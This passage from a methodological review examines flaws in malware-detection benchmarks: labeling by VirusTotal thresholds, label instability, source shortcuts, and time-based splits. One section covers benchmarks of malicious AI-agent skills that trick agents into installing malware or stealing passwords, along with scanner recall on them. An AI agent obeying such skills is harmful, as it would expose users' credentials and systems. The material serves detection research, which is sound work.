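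3. Label a file benign if no engine flags it and malicious if at least five unrelated engines do. Discard the rest.
4. Group each week's files by type and label, and draw from each group at random until it reaches a fixed weekly quota. Skip files over 100 megabytes.
5. During the draw, also skip any file that closely resembles one already chosen from the same week.

| File type | Malicious files per week | Benign files per week | Share of the dataset |
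|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows programs | 15,000 | 15,000 | 59% |
| 64-bit Windows programs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
| Programs for Microsoft's .NET platform | 2,500 | 2,500 | 10% |
| Android apps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8% |
| PDF documents | 500 | 500 | 2% |
| Linux programs | 250 | 250 | 1% |

The first 52 weeks form the training set, and the last 12 form the test set. Because the mix of files is the same every week, a fall in a detector's score over time must come from changes in the files themselves. The quotas also remove some real-world variation, such as a week with a burst of malware or a sudden rise in malicious PDFs. A single score for the whole test set mostly reflects performance on 32-bit Windows programs.

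Both classes come from the same service, which avoids the crudest form of the store shortcut. A subtler form is still possible, because people upload Android apps to it from any store. The features for Android apps cover only things like file size, byte statistics and text patterns, not permissions or program code. A detector using only these features still has a ROC AUC of 0.987. It may be detecting real differences in how malware authors build their apps, or differences between stores. Testing each store separately would help to tell which.

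**Near-duplicates.** An ordinary file hash changes completely if one byte changes, so it finds only exact copies. Joyce and colleagues used TLSH, a hash that gives similar files similar values, and treated two files as near-duplicates if the distance between their hashes was 30 or less. Earlier research found that this threshold wrongly links unrelated files in about 2 of every 100,000 comparisons.

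Joyce and colleagues compared files only within the same week, so a slightly altered copy of a training file can appear in the test set. This is partly realistic, since old malware keeps circulating, but it means that a high score reflects both recognising known malware and detecting new malware. Known malware is plentiful, with 12 of the 6,787 families supplying 34% of the malicious files. When the detector was tested on 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training set, its PR AUC was 0.899, against 0.997 on the full test set. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because malware made up less than 1% of the smaller test and half of the full one.

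Making half the test files malware inflates precision, F1 and PR AUC. It also leaves fewer benign files, which makes measurements of very low false positive rates less reliable. If the 606,000 test files had been 10% malware, about 545,000 would have been benign instead of 303,000.

**The discarded files.** Leaving out ambiguous files, those flagged by between one and four engines, is a form of the data snooping that Arp and colleagues describe. Chow and colleagues found that, in AndroZoo, requiring four engines leaves out more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags.

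Suppose that 10,000 files arrive in a day, of which 9,000 are clearly benign, 500 clearly malicious and 500 ambiguous. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% on the clearly benign files raises 90 false alarms. If it also flags half of the ambiguous files, analysts have another 250 alarms to review, which a test without ambiguous files would miss. Testers who cannot label these files can still keep them in the test set and report how many the detector flags.

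### The same faults in benchmarks of AI-agent skills

Agent skills are packages of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when they suit the user's request. Attackers publish malicious skills, for instance to steal passwords, and by 2026 researchers had put together several collections for testing detectors.

To build *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources. They removed copies, including those that differed only in formatting, which reduced the malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539. They also left out 34 skills that one source labelled malicious and another benign. The final benchmark has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills.

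Researchers in one study split the files in three ways and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding malicious and benign skills. Macro-F1 was 0.932 with a random split and only slightly lower, 0.916, when they kept malicious skills built on the same template on the same side of the split. It fell to 0.665 when they held out three whole sources for testing.

On the held-out sources the classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, compared with 9.4% under the random split. One likely reason is that the benign skills had little variety. Only five of the 13 sources supplied benign skills that met Wang and colleagues' standard of evidence, and they held out two of those. About 97% of the benign skills left for training came from a single source. A classifier trained this way can learn to recognize that source and treat everything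 else as suspicious.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to lower the false positive rate. Training and testing on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills reduced it to 43.3%, but deleting the standard phrases that some dataset builders' tools leave in generated skills did not reduce it. They do not attribute the false positives to the sources alone, because the three held-out sources differ in many ways at once. For example, one contains only malicious skills and another is 96% benign.

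*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, shows how the mix of attacks can change which detector looks best. It combines 703 malicious skills collected from public registries with 3,214 that a language model generated across 108 combinations of attack type and hiding method. The benchmark includes a generated skill only if a test run in an isolated environment, or a second model that judged the run, confirmed the malicious behaviour.

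VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the full benchmark, near the bottom of 12 configurations of existing tools. On the 703 collected skills, it was 87.9%, ahead of most of the other tools. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each attack type, weighted by how common the type is. Of the collected skills, 87% trick the agent or user into installing malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, which accounts for about 86 of the 87.9 percentage points. Its recall was between 7% and 17% on data theft, password theft and attempts to gain extra privileges.

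Guo and colleagues conclude that testing only on collected skills is misleading. The full benchmark is no better as a guide to what users encounter, because its designers set the mix of attacks to cover every combination. The collected skills are a weak guide too, since two accounts published 81% of them. Part of that concentration may come from the search method, because Guo and colleagues looked for other skills by accounts already known to be malicious. Recall for each attack type, which they also report for the collected skills, is more useful than overall recall on either set, because anyone with an estimate of the real mix can use it to calculate a weighted average.

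Their benchmark would also be risky as training data. The generated malicious skills imitate skills from one marketplace, SkillsMP, while the benign skills are the most downloaded ones on another, ClawHub. A classifier trained on these files could learn to tell the two marketplaces apart, or to tell human writing from generated writing.

### Checks for a source effect

A tester can hold out each source in turn, train on the others, and report recall and false positive rate for each held-out source. Both rates can be measured only on sources that contain both malware and benign files. Wang and colleagues had four such sources, and their classifier's false positive rate ranged from 50% to 93% across them, with recall between 67% and 100%. Pooling the results would hide that range. A source can also give a bad result because it supplied most of the training examples for one class, so holding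 it out left too few.

Training a simple model only on facts about a file's origin, such as its store, archive or upload date, also helps. If this model separates the classes well, the dataset contains a shortcut. Based on the store records that Chow and colleagues published, a rule that flags every app not listed on Google Play would flag 90% of the malware and 0.01% of the goodware in APIGraph. At a malware share of 10%, its F1 would be 0.95, higher than HCC's 0.91. On Transcendent, the same rule would have an F1 of about 0.53. Detectors don't see the store records, so this doesn't prove that HCC used the shortcut, but it shows how much a detector could gain from features that reveal the store.

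Looking at the features with the largest weights can expose a shortcut, as it did with play.google.com. For a linear detector like DREBIN, this takes only sorting the weights, while neural networks need separate explanation methods, which are less reliable. The tester can then remove any suspicious feature, retrain the detector, and test it again on files from a source it has not seen.

Finding no suspicious features is only weak evidence that a classifier hasn't learned to recognize the sources of its data. Wang and colleagues searched the top features of their classifiers for the names and identifiers of the source datasets and found none, yet the strongest classifier still flagged 62.4% of the benign skills from new sources. Many ordinary words, each with a small weight, can together identify a source, so a test on held-out sources is still necessary.

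## Deciding which files count as malicious

In a dataset of millions of files, nobody has checked by hand which ones are malicious. Researchers look the files up on VirusTotal and rely on its antivirus engines. VirusTotal gives no overall verdict. According to *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, it reports each engine's answer and a count, such as 34 of 72. The researcher turns that count into a label. If *d* engines flag a file and *t* is the VirusTotal threshold, the usual rule is:

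- *d* ≥ *t*: malicious
- *d* = 0: benign
- 0 < *d* < *t*: grayware, which researchers usually leave out

The same rule labels both the training and test files, so a detector's measured recall is the share of the engines' malicious verdicts that it reproduces.

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that relied on VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they labeled files, 82 counted a file as malicious if a set number of engines flagged it, and in 50 of those a single engine was enough. In 104 of the 115 papers, researchers checked each file's results only once.

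### Verdicts change from day to day

To test how misleading a single scan can be, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files that were first uploaded to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. The researchers then had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for more than a year.

They counted 2.6 million flips, meaning changes in one engine's verdict on one file between consecutive scans. About two-thirds were part of short glitches, in which the verdict changed and then immediately changed back. Most flips coincided with an engine update, but 15% occurred when the engine had the same version and update date on both days.

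With a threshold of one, 41.6% of the files were labeled malicious on some days and benign on others, compared with 3.1% at a threshold of two. The figure stayed below 10% for every threshold from 2 to 31, but rose to 30% at 40.

VirusTotal also added nine engines and dropped four during the study, so the threshold of "at least four engines" is a slightly different test each year.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a stable label can still be wrong. Their first measurement used only Windows programs. When they repeated it on 2,071 Android apps for 46 days, they saw the same general pattern, although different engines were unstable.

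### Engines that vote together

A file can reach a threshold of five detections without five independent opinions, because some engines give nearly identical verdicts. Zhu and colleagues compared the engines' verdicts over time and found five groups of such engines. The largest group had six members, including BitDefender, GData and ESET-NOD32, and any two of them had almost the same verdict history on about 98% of the files. If that group wrongly flags a harmless program, the program gets six detections and counts as malware at a threshold of two, four or five.

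Some of these groups have a simple explanation. ZoneAlarm runs Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast merged in 2016. It is less clear why Microsoft's verdicts match those of McAfee and Cyren. Some engines also tended to change a verdict within a week of other engines doing so. They may be copying, or several companies may read the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

Joyce and colleagues tried to deal with this in EMBER2024 by counting only engines not known to be related through, for example, a licence, a takeover or a public agreement to share data. This handles cases like ZoneAlarm, but it may not handle Microsoft and McAfee, whose link shows up only in their verdicts.

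Engines can also make the same mistake independently. Zhu and colleagues made their own test files, so they knew which were malicious. They ran four ransomware programs through two obfuscation tools, which scramble code to make it hard to read, and got 120 new malicious files. They used the same tools on two harmless programs to get 80 benign files, and compiled another 156 benign programs without obfuscation. Almost no engine flagged the unobfuscated programs, but about three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one obfuscated benign file, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of those files.

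On the undisguised goodware, thresholds from 2 to 15 gave good labels. With the disguised goodware, only thresholds of about 45 to 55 gave a precision above 95%, and those thresholds missed about half of the malware. These figures come from only two harmless programs, which is a small sample. But companies do obfuscate legitimate software to protect their code, and a low threshold will label some of it malicious. A detector trained on those labels can learn to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware, and a test set labeled the same way will count that error as correct.

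### When "benign" means that no engine has objected

In *Maat*, Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) describe an Android app that an earlier dataset listed as benign. No engine had flagged it when VirusTotal last scanned it, in 2013. When they resubmitted it in 2018, 17 engines flagged it as adware. Six months later the number had fallen to ten, and AVG, Kaspersky and Microsoft still did not flag it. VirusTotal does not rescan old files automatically, so the 2013 result would have remained until someone requested a new scan.

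Rescanning files before labelling them catches some of the malware that antivirus engines miss at first. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues required every file they labelled benign to have a scan at least 30 days after its first upload. Scanning only on the day of upload would have mislabelled all 6,315 files in the dataset's challenge set as benign.

Other malware stays undetected for much longer. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps that security companies or independent analysts had described in published reports. Some of the apps in the Gigabud family had no detections on VirusTotal, so the usual rule labels them benign at every threshold.

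One response is to require positive evidence that a file is harmless. In *MALET & Katalina*, Attigah and Igbe (2026) gathered 44,457 macOS programs that no engine had flagged. They checked for signs of trust such as passing Apple's own malware check, a valid signing certificate and a known developer, and accepted only 25,835 programs (58%) as benign with high confidence. The status of the rest is unknown, though many are probably harmless.

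This approach can create a new problem, because 93% of the malicious files in the same collection are unsigned. If most of the benign files are signed, a detector could score well just by checking for a signature, much as Android detectors can score well by recognising which app store an app came from.

Evidence of a file's origin doesn't prove whether it is malicious, either. In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of Windows memory images, which are copies of everything in a running computer's memory. The images are labeled benign because they are in a folder for uninfected machines, but ordinary triage rules flagged every one of them. The rules may be too sensitive, the machines may not have been clean, or the copying may have garbled the data, so Chudasama and colleagues call the labels unverified rather than wrong.

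### Two engines, four, five or fifteen

Current datasets use quite different thresholds for how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it counts as malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues required four and dropped grayware, and Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, did the same for a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. EMBER2024 requires five unrelated engines, and APIGraph required 15. Chow and colleagues argue that researchers must use a threshold of two.

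Their reason is that the threshold also determines which malware gets into the dataset. If much of the grayware that a threshold of four drops from AndroZoo (the 56% mentioned earlier) is real malware, the test contains mostly malware that engines already recognise, which is probably the easiest kind to detect. They chose a threshold of two because Zhu and colleagues had found it to be the lowest with stable labels.

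To measure the effect, Chow and colleagues rebuilt the malware in APIGraph and Transcendent at three thresholds, keeping the number of malicious apps per month the same, and drew each sample three times. They report AUT (Area Under Time), which is roughly a detector's average score over successive test months. These are the values for HCC, with F1 as the score:

| VirusTotal threshold | APIGraph, whole test period | APIGraph, last 18 months | Transcendent |
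|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.84 (original dataset) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.46 (original dataset) |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

On APIGraph, lowering the threshold from 15 engines to four made no significant difference over the whole period, but lowering it to two reduced performance by 0.07. The gap was larger in the last 18 months, when the test apps were furthest in time from the training data. On Transcendent the differences were not significant, so the threshold explains only part of the large gap between the two datasets.

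F1 may have dropped on APIGraph because malware that only two or three engines flag is harder to detect, in which case the lower score is more realistic. Or some of the apps flagged by so few engines may be harmless, in which case HCC classified them correctly and the labels were wrong. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence favours low thresholds. In the collection of Bai and colleagues, apps in the least-detected family, RelayNFC, had 12 to 14 detections each, so a threshold of 15 would remove the whole family from a dataset. A threshold of four would remove the least-detected apps in another family, Necro, which had only three detections each.

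Other evidence is less favourable to a threshold of two. Zhu and colleagues showed that this threshold gives stable labels on Windows files, but they advise against low thresholds where the goodware may be obfuscated. Salem and colleagues analysed 200 Android apps by hand. On the 100 apps from 2019, thresholds of three or four gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one or requiring half the engines to agree, but the thresholds' accuracy changed within four months.

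The 56% figure also overstates what lowering the threshold to two would recover, because it includes apps with exactly one detection.

The disagreement is about apps with two or three detections, which include the malware that is hardest to detect but are also the least certain to be malware. Joyce and colleagues exclude them to keep the labels clean, while Chow and colleagues keep them so that the test set resembles the whole population of malware. Analysts could settle much of this by checking a random sample of these apps by hand and reporting how many are malicious. Until someone does, a threshold of two better represents the malware in circulation, and a threshold of four or five gives a more trustworthy false positive rate because it puts fewer harmless apps into the malicious training class.

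For other kinds of software, the choice of scanner can matter more than the threshold. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on 67,453 AI-agent skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of them and SkillSpector flagged 48.71%, though SkillSpector's flags are only advisory. In total, 52.8% of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner. Depending on the labeling rule, the share counted as malware could be about 8% or more than half.

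### Family names are less reliable still

Some tests also require each file's malware family, for example to measure recall on families that were not in the training data. Antivirus engines give different names to the same family, so tools such as AVClass standardize the names and pick the most common one.

In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) checked antivirus-based labels against 3,095 Windows malware files from 454 families. They took the correct family names from detailed reports by analysts at 14 security organisations. A majority vote of antivirus engines gave the right family for 62.10% of the files, and AVClass did so for 46.78%.

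Newer tools have not solved the problem. Bai and colleagues found that AVClass2 and ClarAVy, a more recent tool, agreed with each other but contradicted the published reports on 25.38% of the apps that both named. Two family classifiers were over 96% accurate when trained on names from the reports, but only about 60% accurate when trained on names from antivirus engines. Some of that loss comes from grouping the right apps under the wrong name, which matters less for detection. Malware also often gets no family name at all. In *MASCOT* (2025), a collection of malware source code, only 9.6% of the specimens got one from VirusTotal reports.

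These error rates count wrong family names on files that everybody agrees are malicious, so they do not mean that 40% of malicious labels are wrong. Wrong names do affect tests on unseen families. EMBER2024 takes its family names from ClarAVy, and a misnamed file may seem to belong to a new family even though the detector saw its relatives in training.

### How wrong labels limit a score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 files, of which 100 carry the label malicious and 9,900 the label benign. Ten of the 9,900 are really malware that no engine has caught. A perfect detector flags all 110 malicious files and nothing else. Scored against the labels, it gets the following:

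- Recall: 100 / 100 = 100%
- False positive rate: 10 / 9,900 = 0.1%
- Precision: 100 / 110 = 91%

The true FPR is zero and the true precision is 100%. Label errors lower the measured precision by 9 percentage points, so no detector that catches all of this malware can score better. Converting the result to a lower malware share increases the error. At a share of 0.1%, the measured FPR of 0.1% gives a precision of about 50%, even though the detector makes no mistakes.

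Adding more files doesn't correct for wrong labels. With a million files labelled benign and the same one in a thousand mislabelled, the test would measure the 0.1% FPR very precisely, but that figure would still be wrong. On EMBER2024's test set, an FPR of 0.01% corresponds to about 30 benign files. If 30 of the files labelled benign are undetected malware, a perfect detector would appear to have that rate, and a detector could score lower only by missing some of that malware.

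Wrong labels can also put detectors in the wrong order. Let *e* be the fraction of benign-labelled files that are really malware, *F* the true FPR, and *R*ᵤ the recall on this hidden malware. Then:

measured FPR = (1 − *e*)*F* + *eR*ᵤ

Suppose *e*, the share of files labelled benign that are actually malware, is 0.1%. Detector A has a true FPR of 0.02% and catches 90% of this hidden malware, so its measured FPR is 0.11%. Detector B has a true FPR of 0.05% and catches only 10% of the hidden malware, so its measured FPR is 0.06%. B raises two and a half times as many false alarms as A and misses more of the hidden malware, yet its measured FPR is about half of A's. Detectors that repeat the antivirus engines' mistakes benefit most from this error, and training on the engines' verdicts encourages them to do so.

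Errors in the malicious class have a similar effect on recall. If five of the 100 files labelled malicious are harmless, a perfect detector has a measured recall of 95%. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for models that predict which apps Google will remove from its store, since even a perfectly corrected model would score lower for disagreeing with wrong test labels.

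### What can be done, and at what cost

Scoring the detector at several thresholds is the easiest step. A tester can keep the trained detector, relabel the test files at thresholds of, say, 2, 4 and 15 detections, and report each result. This takes minutes if the engine counts are available. Reporting recall separately for malware with 2–3, 4–14 and 15 or more detections also shows whether the detector fails on the same files as the engines. Retraining at each threshold, as Chow and colleagues did, multiplies the computing time. None of these methods finds malware that every engine misses, so the spread between thresholds does not capture all of the label error.

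Scanning each file on three consecutive days removes most of the short glitches but triples the number of VirusTotal requests. A tester can also count each group of near-identical antivirus engines as one vote, which requires up-to-date data on which engines agree.

Salem and colleagues trained a model to label apps from their VirusTotal scan reports. It was more consistent than fixed thresholds, but it needs retraining as VirusTotal changes. Its training examples were mostly clear cases, since at least half the engines had flagged each malicious app and none had ever flagged the benign ones.

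Waiting a month or more before labelling files gives antivirus engines time to recognise new malware, but it makes the dataset older and delays retraining for detectors in use.

When a detector flags files that are labelled benign, analysts can examine a random sample of them to estimate how many are actually malware. Suppose the detector flags 200 of 100,000 benign-labelled files, a measured false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2%. Analysts examine 50 of the 200 and find that 15, or 30%, are malware. The best estimate is then 140 real false alarms and an FPR of 0.14%. With only 50 files checked, the 95% range for the malware fraction is about 19% to 44%, so the FPR could be from 0.11% to 0.16%, and the tester should report that range.

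*MalTool* (2026) used a check like this on tools for AI agents. Two of the researchers independently inspected 200 randomly chosen tools that a combination of scanners had flagged in a benign collection, and found no clear malicious behaviour. By the rule of 3/*n*, fewer than about 1.5% of the flagged tools are malicious, assuming the inspectors would have recognised an attack.

MOTIF cites an average of ten hours for an analyst to fully examine one unfamiliar malware sample. At that rate, 50 files would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Deciding only whether a file is malicious should usually be quicker.

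Checking only the files where one detector disagrees with the labels can also bias a comparison, because analysts then correct the labels only where it helps that detector. The sample should come from the disagreements of all the detectors being compared, and the analysts should not know which detector flagged each file.

**Estimating missed malware.** Checking disagreements does not reveal malware that both the detector and the engines pass. A tester could look for it in a random sample of files that both label benign, but when such malware is rare the sample has to be huge. To show that fewer than 0.1% of these files are malicious, analysts would have to examine 3,000 of them and find no malware. At ten hours per file, that is about 15 years of work for one person. A realistic audit of a few hundred files can only rule out an error rate above about 1%. The measured recall is therefore an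 upper estimate, and a tester can report how much it would fall under a few plausible error rates. If a test has 1,000 known malicious files and a detector catches 950 of them, its measured recall is 95%. If the detector and every engine missed another 100, its true recall is 86%.

**Training that tolerates wrong labels.** *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) reviews several methods for training on data with wrong labels. One, Differential Training, trains on differently processed versions of the data and treats files with unusual errors as probably mislabelled. These methods can improve a detector but need extra computing. They clean only the training labels, so measuring the improvement still requires a trustworthy test set.

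**Publishing the evidence behind each label.** Chudasama and colleagues propose that every row of a dataset record how certain its label is and what contradicts it. For files labelled through VirusTotal, the minimum is the number of engines that flagged the file and the scan date, which take up almost no space. EMBER2024 includes both, so anyone can raise its threshold from five detections to 15 and score a detector again, but they can't lower it to two because the dataset leaves out files with one to four detections.

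## Splitting training and test files by date

After choosing and labelling the files, the tester has to divide them into a training set and a test set. Cross-validation does this at random, ignoring dates, so a detector can be trained on a file from 2018 and tested on one from 2014, although nobody in 2014 could have had the 2018 file.

### Why random splits flatter a detector

Malware writers often change an existing program a little and release it again, so a family can have thousands of members. A random split scatters each family across the training and test sets. In tenfold cross-validation, each relative of a test file has a 90% chance of being in the training set. If a test file has two relatives, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 99%. In real use, the first files of a new family have no relatives in the training data.

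In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) measured, without using dates, how much a classifier benefits when its training set contains relatives of the test apps. They studied neural networks that sort Android apps into five classes, four of them malicious, based on which functions call which others. The best networks score over 94% on a standard benchmark, where the training and test apps come from the same families of programs. Accuracy fell by up to 45% on a new test set with the same classes but different families within them. For adware, the training apps came from the airpush family and the new test apps from the startapp family. Mistaking one kind of malware for another counts as an error in this task, so accuracy might fall less for a detector that only separates malware from goodware.

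### Rules C1 and C2

Besides C3, on malware share, Pendlebury and colleagues set out two rules about time. C1 says that every training file must be older than every test file:

time(*s*) < time(*t*), for every training file *s* and every test file *t*

The date split also applies to everything the tester derives from data before the test, including the list of features and the threshold. Kan and colleagues cut the two million DREBIN features in their collection to 10,000 to save computing time. They chose the 10,000 with the largest weights in a detector trained only on apps from 2014, so data from the later test years did not influence the choice.

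C1 covers the dates of files but not the dates of their labels. A researcher who labels apps from 2014 with VirusTotal scans from 2019 gives the detector five years of hindsight about which were malicious. Someone training a detector at the end of 2014 would have had only the scans made by then, when more of the malware was still marked as benign. Most datasets use labels from much later scans because they are more accurate. Those labels are the right choice for the test set, but using them for training makes the result somewhat optimistic.

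C2 requires the goodware and malware in each test period to come from the same stretch of time. Android gains new functions with each version. If all the malware in a collection is older than some function and much of the goodware is newer, a detector can learn that any app calling the function is harmless. Kan and colleagues cite MaMaDroid's evaluation as one that drew the two classes from different periods. They recommend applying C2 to the training files as well, since a detector can learn this shortcut from them.

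### Cross-validation against a split by date

Kan and colleagues tested the effect of these rules on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained DREBIN and DeepDrebin under four arrangements. These are the F1 scores, all with 10% malware in both training and test sets:

| Arrangement | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cross-validation over all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
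| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The last row follows both rules, and DREBIN's F1 there is little more than half of its cross-validation score. DeepDrebin's fall looks even steeper, but the study's figures for it are inconsistent. Kan and colleagues also list how many errors each detector made over the four test years. Those counts imply an F1 of 0.47 for DREBIN, which matches the table, and about 0.45 for DeepDrebin, which differs from it. They may have trained DeepDrebin's neural network more than once, with slightly different results.

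The first and last rows differ in training set size as well as in time. Cross-validation trains on about 233,000 apps and the split by date on about 58,000, and a smaller training set alone can lower the score. In the first quarter of 2015, when the training data were still recent, DREBIN's average monthly F1 was 0.75. So at most about 0.10 of the loss comes from the smaller training set, and the rest built up as the apps got newer.

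In the row for mismatched periods, DREBIN did worse than under the realistic split and DeepDrebin did about the same, although one would expect breaking C2 to inflate the scores. A shortcut based on dates probably helps only if the test files repeat the pattern of the training files, as with the app stores. Breaking C2 therefore makes a result hard to interpret, and the score can be too high or too low.

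### AUT, an average over test periods

A single F1 for four years hides the moment at which a detector stops being useful. Kan and colleagues therefore divide the test files into periods, usually months, and calculate the score for each one separately. AUT (Area Under Time) sums these scores up in one number. For a measure *f* with values *f*(1) to *f*(*N*) over *N* periods:

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

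Each term is the average of the scores from two neighbouring periods, which is the area of a trapezium under the curve, and the factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over four months. The neighbouring averages are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, and their mean is 0.58. The ordinary average of the four scores is 0.60. The two results differ because the first and last months count half as much as the others in the trapezium method, but the difference becomes negligible over a long test.

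Over all 48 test months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. DREBIN's yearly AUT fell from 0.72 in 2015 to 0.51 in 2016 and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. DeepDrebin's was 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37 in the same years. Readers need to know how many months an AUT covers, because a longer test usually gives a lower value for the same detector.

The length of the test can also change which detector looks better. Over the first 24 months DeepDrebin led 0.64 to 0.61, in line with the original study, which found that deep learning held up better on apps from 2014 to 2016. Over 48 months that lead disappeared. Kan and colleagues withdrew the general claim and left open when neural networks have an advantage. For the same reason, they suggest reporting AUT over several shorter windows as well as the whole test.

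### How fast detectors decay now

The apps in that test are eight to twelve years old, and Android has changed since. The longest recent test comes from Haque and colleagues, whose dataset, LAMDA, runs from 2013 to 2025 but has no usable entries for 2015. They trained four common kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test set close in time to the training data. They then tested the same detectors on later years without updating them. The best on the held-back months was LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees:

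| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector got worse almost entirely by missing malware. Its false positive rate fell, so an old detector can seem to work well to the analysts who review its alarms while it misses most new malware. One reason for the misses is turnover among malware families. Only ten of the 1,380 families in LAMDA appear in every year of the dataset through 2024.

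F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps each year but found too little malware in 2017 and from 2023 to 2025. This would have lowered F1 in those years even if the detector's error rates had not changed, but probably not by much. At the error rates in the last row, cutting the malware share from 50% to 10% would lower F1 only from 0.52 to 0.49. Recall, which does not depend on the malware share, fell by well over half.

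Two details of the experiment slightly favour the detector. Haque and colleagues trained it on apps from most of 2014 before testing it on apps from December 2013, which breaks C1 for half of the baseline. They also built the feature list from the training portions of all the years, so it reflects later apps. Their starting F1 of 0.97 is therefore somewhat inflated, though neither detail could produce a fall as large as the one they found.

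The same four kinds of detector decayed much less on APIGraph. LightGBM, trained on APIGraph apps from 2012, had an F1 of 0.86 on apps from 2013, 0.67 on 2014 and 0.68 on 2015 to 2018. APIGraph's widely flagged malware and steadier mix of families probably explain much of the difference, so how fast a detector seems to decay depends heavily on which malware the researchers collected.

The most recent figures for a single store are low even when the gap between training and test data is short. On the Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 that Chow and colleagues sampled, the average AUT of five detectors ranged from 0.27 for RAMDA to 0.46 for HCC. The sample's VirusTotal threshold of two probably lowers these scores, in addition to decay.

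Windows detectors seem to last longer. *EXE-Bench* trained 30 of them on EMBER files from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on a random tenth of the EMBER files and on Windows files dated 2019 to 2022. The best detector on the later files, a tree model that uses EMBER's features, fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.78. MalConv fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The later files came from a different collection, Speakeasy, with only seven malware families, so it is unclear how much of each drop is due to the passage of time and how much to the change of source. The best models' scores also rose and fell from one period to the next rather than declining steadily.

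Kan and colleagues avoided a change of source by training a tree model on EMBER's files from the first three months of 2017 and testing it on those from the next 21. Its AUT was 0.80. Most of the loss came at the start of 2018, but EMBER's creators had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 files, so that drop is weak evidence of natural change. A detector tested on PDF documents from 2012 had an AUT of 0.97, though that test lasted only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and PDF malware change more slowly than Android malware because the platforms do. The labels probably contribute too, since the Windows test counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it.

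### Which date to trust

C1 and C2 are only as good as the dates, and a file can have several.

| Date | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build date | When the developer compiled the program, according to the file itself | Anyone can change it, and Android's developer tools released after 2016 leave it out by default |
| Publication date | When the file appeared in a store | An app in several stores has several dates, and most Windows programs have none |
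| First submission | When someone first uploaded the file to VirusTotal | The upload can come long after release |
| Crawl date | When an archive such as AndroZoo downloaded the file | It depends on the archive's schedule |

Suppose a criminal builds an app in 2014 and publishes it in 2016. Splitting the files by build date puts the app in the 2014 training set, although no antivirus company could have had it then. Publication date puts it in the 2016 test set, because that is when users would have encountered it.

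Chow and colleagues insist on publication dates for this reason, and they ran an experiment to show the effect of build dates. They recreated the sampling of Transcendent, whose apps have build dates from 2014 to 2018, twice. One version drew only on apps that AndroZoo already held when the Transcendent apps were collected, and the other drew on everything in the archive in May 2025. Both versions covered the same date range and had the same number of malicious apps per month. In the 2025 version, a larger share of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. Old malware had kept arriving in the archive with its old build dates, and industry contacts confirmed that it still circulates years later. The result of a test by build date therefore depends partly on when the researcher downloaded the apps.

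Kan and colleagues defend build dates. They note that AndroZoo's maintainers recommend them, and when they checked 25,000 of their own apps, the build date always matched the date VirusTotal first saw the file. That check covers only apps from 2014 to 2018, before the missing dates became common. It also compares build dates only with VirusTotal's records, so it doesn't show when an app reached a store.

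Chow and colleagues compared Google Play publication dates with VirusTotal submission dates for 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. For each month, they measured the similarity between the list of apps that appeared on Google Play and the list of apps first submitted to VirusTotal, where 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they have no app in common. The average similarity was between 0.13 and 0.23, depending on the year and the class. For AndroZoo's crawl dates, it was mostly between 0.58 and 0.76, but only 0.24 for goodware in 2022.

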